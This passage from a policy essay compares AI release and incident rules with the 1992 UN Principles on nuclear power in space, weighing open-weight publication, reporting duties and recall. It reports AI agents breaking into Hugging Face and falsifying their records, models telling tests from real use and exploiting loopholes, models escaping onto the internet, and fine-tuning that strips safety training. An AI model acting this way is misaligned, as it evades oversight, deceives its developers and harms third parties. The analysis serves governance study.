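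The consequences also depend on who is using the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like the original developer's, and note that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Zhang says most evaluations describe the attacker vaguely and proposes that testers specify six things in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make evaluations easier to compare, but it would not show how many such attackers exist or what they will try. Unlike a propellant fire acting on a capsule, an attacker can search for the weakest point, trying one method after another until something works.

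There are no accident rates for AI either. NASA could count how many rockets of a given type had flown and how many had failed. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but calculating a rate would also require the number of test runs and an agreed definition of an incident. Developers of open models cannot even count incidents, because they cannot see how people use the models.

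A test also may not show how a model will behave in real use. A plutonium capsule melts at the same temperature in a furnace as in re-entry, but Tse and colleagues report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This matters most for questions about conduct, such as whether an agent will hide its mistakes or work against its operator. It should matter less for a worst-case study like OpenAI's, which trains the model to do the harmful task as well as it can.

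Testing an AI system can itself do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. The 1992 Principles let operators test a reactor on the ground at almost zero power, which shows that it works while keeping it nearly harmless. Nobody has an equivalent test for a model, because an evaluator measuring how well an agent attacks networks has to let it attack something.

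### Assessments that end in words

The effect of all this is visible in the most detailed assessments that companies now publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses at length whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by working against human intentions. It states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It describes "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" as "very unlikely", and the company's precautions as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

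METR, the evaluator that had examined OpenAI's agents, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

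The review was light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The conclusion is still uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to rely on such assessments, because it rests on the models' limited ability, a reason that stops applying as models improve. The report also concerned models on Anthropic's own computers, which is an easier case than published weights.

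A second review, with much wider access, found that agreeing on a threshold does not settle whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI research dangerously. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

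Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who had examined OpenAI's agents, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about auditing companies' safety claims, because companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model's behaviour or only taught it to pass the tests.

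### Early launch assessments were guesses too

A defender of advance assessment can reply, largely correctly, that space agencies started with very little data and assessed their launches anyway. In an appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA had planned to launch the plutonium generators of its Galileo probe on a shuttle in May 1986. The shuttle program eventually lost two of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is slightly higher than the engineers' estimate.

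The early assessments were useful despite their poor estimates. Tests ruled out the plutonium spheres planned for Nimbus B because the design was bad regardless of how often the rocket would fail. Likewise, if the altered model in OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment had reached High, the company would have had a reason to withhold the weights, however likely an attacker was to alter it in the same way.

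Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, make a related case from nuclear power, which they consider the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries they examine. They want developers to document how they weighed safety against other aims, and why, though they accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a meltdown. They also warn that before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear industry followed its formal procedures while keeping awkward findings out of sight through what two researchers they cite call "strategic overlooking". A long assessment therefore does not prove that anybody looked for the worst case.

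The reply fails on one point. Launch data were sparse at first, but they improved because each flight added to the record of much the same rockets, and engineers could test a capsule design once and use it for decades. Each new AI model, however, is a different product, and what assessors learned about the last one goes out of date within months, as Moonshot's two releases show. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe".

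The 1992 Principles' rules for plutonium generators suggest a way to decide without a risk figure. They assume that a rocket carrying a generator may crash, however likely or unlikely that is, and require a capsule that would keep the plutonium contained. An AI developer following the same approach would assume that somebody capable will fine-tune the model's weights for harm, and test how far that person could get. The developer could publish the weights if the altered model stayed clearly below a level of danger that someone else had set beforehand. If the test was inconclusive, as it may often be, the developer could keep the model on its own computers, where a mistake is easier to correct.

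## What must AI developers do before release and after an incident?

Few rules set a danger threshold for developers to test their models against. Laws in force in the European Union and California mostly let the largest developers choose their own thresholds, but require them to assess their models and report certain incidents. The American federal arrangement is voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a similar core in state bills and foreign rules, which is that developers write, follow and publish a safety framework.

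### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any "general-purpose" model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, that a company places on the EU market. It imposes heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Leading models now exceed that level.

The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so this notice can come well before release. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, to reduce the risks it finds, to protect the model from theft, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a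 model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

"Without undue delay" is as elastic as anything in the 1992 Principles, but a code of practice from July 2025 puts numbers on it. Developers who sign the code agree to send a first report within these periods of learning that their model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
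|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

They also agree to give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by about the time it goes on the market. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

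The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the extra time it gives businesses is for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, according to White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

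On paper, the Act covers weights published abroad, because it applies wherever the provider is based and its preamble lists direct download as a way of placing a model on the market. Open-weight models under free licences are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Moonshot therefore has much the same legal duties as OpenAI if Europeans can download Kimi K3 and its training compute passed the threshold for systemic risk. But it would be harder to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe.

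Under the Act's recall power, recalling an AI system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. That works for a hosted model, but once a model's weights are published, the most the Commission could achieve is the removal of download pages.

People who alter a published model also mostly escape the Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The researchers who undid a Llama 2 model's safety training for under $200 used far less than that. So the person who makes a model dangerous usually has no duty to test it or report on it. The original developer has those duties but cannot see what happened to the model.

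Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. The Act's preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes, but only if the use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. The second condition is hard to meet when agents break into another company's servers, and an internal research model had the largest confirmed role in the July attack on Hugging Face.

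### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a statement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, describes it as the first American law to require transparency about the safety plans of the most advanced models. The law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold, and places the heaviest requirements on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

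These large developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Like the 1992 rule on publishing assessment results, this requirement allows publication at the last moment and does not require anyone to approve the assessment. About every three months, large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally.

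After an incident, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Those deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. A loss of control counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York's law also requires actual harm. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it as a loss of control. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and some of the agents did falsify their records. But that clause applies only where the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a company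 could dispute whether the increase was material. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI under different laws, which fits the view that SB 53 gives the state little power over this kind of event, though there may be other reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California normally allows 15 days, and it allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's first year under SB 53, stresses that how the state applies the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York's amendments are an early example of California's influence.

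Both states treat publishing a model's weights as a release. SB 53 defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, so a developer must publish its report by the time it publishes the weights. Developers have no such duty for weights that were public before 2026 unless they issue a substantially modified version. The law does not exempt foreign developers, but to enforce it California would need a court with jurisdiction over the company, and a Chinese laboratory that only posts files online could ignore the law with few consequences.

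### The federal arrangement

The White House has an agreement with American developers under which the government reviews new models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, a company may submit a closed model, one whose weights it keeps, and the government examines it under agreed security terms. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, which states that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said it was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3.

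In late September, President Trump and six companies signed a second agreement, a voluntary accord on how companies control their models, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political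 Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

This arrangement looks voluntary in law, but rather less so for an American company with a hosted model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that saw this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to cooperate when invited. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) even say, in *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter *Transformer*, that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The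 arrangement hardly exists for a Chinese company. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting the government's good graces, and "China doesn't care about that."

The June directive, an export control, worked within hours because Anthropic held the weights. American export rules generally do not apply to technology and software already published, and a January 2025 rule on model weights, which the Commerce Department abandoned that May, exempted open ones. Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. A government can restrict the developer before publication, and afterwards it can still put pressure on companies that rent out computers, or restrict chips.

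The administration has weighed several measures of that kind against Chinese open models. According to Axios, these include adding their makers to the Entity List, which would bar Americans from dealing with them unless they had a licence, and issuing an official advisory discouraging people from using the models. Because an advisory warns users, it is the closest of these measures to notification about published weights.

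### China

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so Chinese law governs their release more directly than EU or California law does. The main Chinese law, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, has been in force since August 2023. It requires providers whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. A company such as Moonshot, which runs a chatbot in China, must therefore deal with the regulator before offering it.

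But the Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude model developers who do not offer such a service. They do not clearly cover posting weights for foreigners to download. The assessment also mainly covers content, such as politically forbidden answers, so a model could do well on it while being very good at breaking into computers.

Since November 2025, China has also required ordinary network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to report them within one hour. These rules suit a company that finds intruders on its own network, but not a developer, in China or abroad, that learns that strangers are misusing a model it published last year.

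If Beijing adopts the export controls on weights that it is reportedly considering, it would be able to stop these models before publication, which no other government can do. Its motive would probably be commercial and strategic, but the effect on other countries' safety could be the same as if safety were the motive.

### Bills before Congress

Three American proposals, none of which is law, would go further than any of the rules above. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They also report that none would override stronger state laws.

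| Proposal | Who would test | What would happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The developer would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |

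The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these measures that would both set a danger threshold from outside the company and test models against it, including models used only internally. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, adds civil penalties and incident reporting, and describes the proposal as a minimum that state laws may exceed.

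The bill's weak point is timing. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, its standards would apply from mid-2028. Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to a model far better at hacking in about three months, so several generations of open models would come out before the standards applied.

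The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that would require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that tested a model as a hosted service and found it safe enough could not rely on that assessment to publish the weights. This describes the July version, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

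The July text also covers incidents better than the state laws do. It makes loss of control reportable whether or not anyone is hurt, along with theft of the weights and serious deception of the developer. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have been reportable.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The developer of a new open model therefore could not excuse what it reveals by arguing that it adds little to what rival models already reveal. Another clause supports that argument, though, because it counts help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available", and help from a model that anyone can download is arguably publicly available.

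The bill's review clauses are also flawed, because the regulator must reconsider the thresholds for coverage every two years but may only raise them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could in time fall below the threshold of 10^26 calculations, which the regulator could not lower.

A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a report that ArcaMax republished, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it displaces. The July bill would override only newer state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients, and Trahan's revision no longer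 overrides stronger state laws.

Other bills handle weights less carefully. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Rep. Lieu's office. The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies that other people hold, so Congress would have to decide whether to exempt such developers or forbid them to publish their weights. A 2025 Senate bill on congress.wiki avoids one ambiguity by defining deployment to include releasing an open-source system.

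No version of these bills would affect weights that are already public, beyond what the government could ask of companies hosting them. The July FRONTIER text might apply to weights published abroad, because it covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". That might include a Chinese laboratory with American customers, provided it also met the spending threshold of $1 billion over three years. Even then, an order to suspend release would work only if someone in Beijing complied.

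### Would licensing weights restrict free speech?

Any American law that required permission to publish model weights would raise questions under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government control. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government forbids publication in advance.

A loose precedent dates from the 1990s, when the US government treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export and required a licence for it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint on source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the courts never finally decided whether the scheme was lawful. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

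It is harder to argue that model weights are speech than that source code is. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what a developer was thinking. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections either way.

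The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A licensing body must decide quickly, any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and the government must go to court and carry the burden of proof. A regulator following those rules could briefly delay a release for testing but would need evidence to refuse it. An inconclusive test might not be enough, which would make it hard to require a developer to keep its weights private whenever the results are unclear. The government could more easily ask the developer to accept the burden of proof voluntarily or as a condition of a contract.

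The law also makes it easier to regulate what a thing does than what it expresses. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. By that reasoning, a licensing rule tied to a model's measured ability to do something, such as take over a computer network, is more likely to survive a court challenge than one tied to the subjects the model can discuss.

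Foreign publishers abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive what they publish. The Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that the Post Office could not make people ask in writing for foreign communist propaganda before delivering it. This supports Sharma's doubt that a complete ban on downloading Chinese model weights would be lawful.

### The 1992 duties, one by one

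The Principles apply to governments and AI rules mostly apply to companies, so no AI rule matches a Principle exactly. The table compares the main duties in the Principles with the closest AI rules, using proposed rules only where none are in force.

| Duty in the 1992 Principles | Nearest AI rule | Does it help with published weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Use nuclear power only where other sources cannot reasonably do the job | None in force. The July FRONTIER text would require that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Only before publication |
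| Assess safety before launch and publish the results | SB 53's public report, and the EU's evaluation duty, with results going mainly to the AI Office | Yes, for new releases by developers the law can reach |
| Warn states at risk, and the UN, as soon as a malfunction is known | Reports to a home regulator: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from 2027, and 2 to 15 days under the EU code | Only if the developer finds out |
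| Help an affected state to find and clean up the material | None. Voluntary UN norms ask states to respond to requests for help over cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Hardly |
| State responsibility for private operators | None specific to AI | No |
| Compensation that includes search, recovery and clean-up | None in force. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions against others | Unclear |
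| Reopen the text for revision within two years | Yearly Californian recommendations from 2027, and periodic reviews in the EU | Later releases only |

The necessity test has no real equivalent for AI, because no law in force requires a developer to consider whether a smaller or hosted model would do the same job as publishing weights. Weighing benefits against risk, as in the July FRONTIER text, is a different test, and it is almost impossible to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody can list the uses in advance. A necessity test might be easier to apply to the narrower choice between hosting and publishing.

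AI law is stricter than the Principles about when a warning is due, but does less to get it to those who need it. California, New York and the EU code all set reporting deadlines, while the Principles give no number of days. Those reports all go to the developer's regulator. None of the AI rules above would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, which needed to know, that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare portal. Ordinary data breach laws can require notice to victims, usually when personal information is involved. The information in the Medicare case did not include medical records.

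The largest gap is in state responsibility. In space, a government is internationally responsible for the activities of its private companies. On the ground, a state is ordinarily responsible for its own organs and for people acting on its instructions or under its control, and a private laboratory is usually neither. Canada could claim compensation from the Soviet Union for Cosmos 954 without arguing about who had built the satellite. A country harmed by an open model from another country would have to show that the government directed the developer or failed to act on something it knew.

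That leaves the victim to sue the company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require claimants to prove carelessness. But only individuals can claim under it, and it covers destroyed or corrupted data only if the data was not for professional use. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. A company like Hugging Face or an agency like Services Australia could not use it to recover the cost of an investigation. They would have to rely on general law, which usually means proving fault. Their position would be roughly similar to Canada's over clean-up costs in 1979, but weaker, because Canada could rely on absolute liability.

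AI law has done better than the Principles on only one duty, scheduled revision. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, and the EU amended it within two years, though much of the amendment gave companies more time to comply. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in the state's AI law.

### Must a state warn others about an AI system out of control?

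No treaty appears to explicitly require countries to notify each other of AI incidents. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification covers only nuclear accidents. Among texts about AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest. It asks its parties to exchange useful information "as appropriate" about AI that could significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could do that at an annual seminar without reporting any specific incident.

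General international law offers an argument by analogy. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 people died. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships, partly because a state may not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. A government that knew a company on its soil had lost control of agents attacking foreign hospitals would be in a somewhat similar position. But network traffic is much less tangible than mines, and no court has applied the rule to AI.

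The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out a more precise duty in its 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders. A state must notify other states likely to be affected by an emergency without delay and by the fastest means it has. States have never turned these articles into a treaty, and they cover only activities that risk harm through their "physical consequences". That clearly includes a reactor but probably not published model weights, unless "physical consequences" covers a power station failing because someone used a model to attack it.

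The existing binding rules are regional and cover cybersecurity in general. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, when a significant incident affects two or more member states, national authorities must inform the other affected states. A break-in by an AI agent could trigger this duty, but only after someone has noticed it and the victims have reported it.

Each of these rules also depends on the government knowing about a loss of control. Most AI developers are private, so a government usually learns of one only if the developer or a victim reports it. An international duty to warn would therefore need a domestic duty to report, with a definition broad enough to include incidents that have not yet hurt anyone. SB 53's definition would leave out most of the incidents a foreign government would want to hear about early.

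Proposals so far are modest. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Venice and called for governments to agree on emergency preparedness, including model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans. In February 2025, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common format for AI incident reports. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory for anyone using the format. It resembles the fixed notice in Principle 5, except that no country has to fill it in or receive it.

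## Is it reasonable to wait for an accident when recall is impossible?

Critics of proposals to regulate advanced AI often argue that nobody yet knows which dangers are real, so lawmakers should wait for events to show them. The harm from waiting depends on what a government can still do after an accident, and if the model's weights have been published, it can do little except regulate the next release.

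### Too early to know, too late to act

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot tell what it will do to society. By the time they can tell, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, harmful effects become visible only once companies have built and sold a technology on a large scale and the economy has come to rely on it.

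The dilemma seems to support neither making rules early nor waiting, since early rules are based on guesses and late ones are weak. Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and preferring choices that people can easily correct if they turn out badly.

By that standard, publishing weights is a poor choice. Governments' control over cars weakened over decades but never disappeared. They required catalytic converters and phased out leaded petrol, and these rules eventually reached almost the whole fleet because old cars wear out. A developer loses control of a published model in a day, and the copies do not wear out.

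Publishing a model's weights also interrupts the learning that Collingridge took for granted. People usually discover a technology's effects by watching it in use, but the developer of an open-weight model can hardly do this.

### What accidents teach

Accidents reveal things that nobody thought to test for. Before July 2026, few people would have written a rule about a thousand supposedly isolated agents pooling their work and falsifying their records. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that some harms emerge only in real use, so no assessment can list them all beforehand.

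Tran does not conclude that governments should wait. The paper proposes that they also prepare to compensate victims, partly on the model of the American nuclear industry. By Tran's account, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators strictly liable, required them to carry private insurance of $50 to $65 million, and added a federal guarantee for larger losses. Congress passed these rules for handling accidents before any serious accident had occurred at an American commercial reactor. Tran acknowledges that under public guarantees, taxpayers cover the losses while companies keep the profits.

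Regulators can also learn from accidents with AI systems that can be recalled. OpenAI was able to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter users and shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the industry learned from both. Anthropic later reported that its own models had escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Anyone who wants evidence from accidents before regulating open-weight models already has some. Regulators might even learn less from an accident with published weights, because investigators could struggle to trace an altered, third-hand copy to the original model.

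The lack of an accident so far is only weak evidence of safety. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that the absence of a catastrophe caused by open-weight models does not show that the models are safe. They argue that without systematic testing, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it.

Waiting does not guarantee well-informed rules either. The 1992 Principles came after the crash of Cosmos 954 and fourteen years of talks, yet their fuel rule excludes the low-enriched uranium NASA now wants to use on the Moon.

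#### Does an accident create the will to act?

Supporters of early rules sometimes concede that governments need a shock before they act. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reports experts' warnings that governments may not take the risks of AI seriously until a catastrophe happens, when it could be too late.

Some history supports waiting for an accident. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) describes the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that a graduate student released by mistake. The worm halted about a tenth of the early internet within a day and led to the first computer emergency response team. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although researchers broadly agreed that it was too soon to attempt this. China then made the practice a crime.

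Administrators could remove the worm from their machines, so it was largely gone when the new response team started work. China's law could deter other scientists, but it could not undo genetic changes that the children may pass on to their own. Published AI weights are closer to those genetic changes than to the worm.

Shocks do not reliably produce agreement, either. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The International Atomic Energy Agency was not founded until 1957. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She finds that states adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

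In the United States, the July 2026 attack has so far led only to a voluntary accord and bills that Congress has not passed. A worse accident might move governments faster, as Chernobyl did, but the model that caused it might already be on thousands of computers.

### Has anyone compared AI with Cosmos 954?

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, although comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Most of the disputes concern the atomic bomb, the Baruch Plan and arms control.

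Critics of these comparisons say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, because it is worth learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This defence fits Cosmos 954 well, since a reactor left in a high orbit becomes less dangerous over time, and there is no equivalent place to leave an AI model until its danger fades.

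A related article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) advises policymakers to study attempts to control dangerous technologies in outer space, cyberspace and biology, because AI development is spread across too many companies and countries to restrict as tightly as nuclear weapons. Ramuš Cvetkovič's *AI—A Possible Solution to the Threats Against Human Lives* discusses Cosmos 954 but asks whether AI could help protect people from falling space objects.

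The nearest parallel is Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in 1976 and the opening example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay on superintelligent AI, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. No technician could reach the probe, but controllers could change its software by radio. In 1982, they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update overwrote the data that pointed the antenna at the Earth, and NASA lost contact for good. The safety of Cosmos 954 also depended on a remedy that failed when it was needed. A developer that plans to switch off a hosted model in an emergency needs to know that the switch works, as OpenAI found when its automatic shutdown failed in September.

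### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a society can develop now or leave alone for a while. Waiting lets the society decide when it knows more about what the untouched land is worth, whereas development cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that developing now is worth less than its expected benefits suggest, even to somebody who does not mind taking risks. Economists call the difference an option value.

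Suppose a new model has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, in which case publishing it would bring society 30 units of benefit, and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it would do 100 units of harm. Publishing now would bring an average gain of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4 units. If six months of hosted use would reveal which kind of model it is, the developer could wait and publish only a sound one, for an average gain of 0.8 × 30 = 24 units. The developer should therefore wait if society loses less than 20 units from the delay.

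Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting now, not that it rules out acting. The decision maker still weighs benefits against costs. Delay helps only if someone learns something during it. A developer that left its model untouched on a private server for six months would lose half a year's benefits and know no more than before. Waiting is also worth less if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

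Option value is a reason to postpone a release, but people who want to wait for an accident would postpone the rule and let releases continue. They could answer that rules are also hard to undo, as the unrevised 1992 Principles show. That is a good reason to give rules review dates with some force. But a legislature can repeal a testing requirement it regrets, which makes the requirement easier to undo than the release of a system that cannot be recalled.

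### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. A new model has a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw. A flaw still present at release does 1,000 units of harm if nobody can recall the model, and 50 if the provider can. An assessment before release costs 2.5 units and catches 60 per cent of serious flaws, which the developer then fixes at no cost.

| | Cannot be recalled | Can be recalled |
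|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without assessment | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 2% × 50 = 1 |
| Harm that assessment prevents | 60% × 20 = 12 | 60% × 1 = 0.6 |
| Cost of assessment | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Net result of assessing | gain of 9.5 | loss of 1.9 |
| Flaw probability at which assessment breaks even | about 0.4% | about 8.3% |

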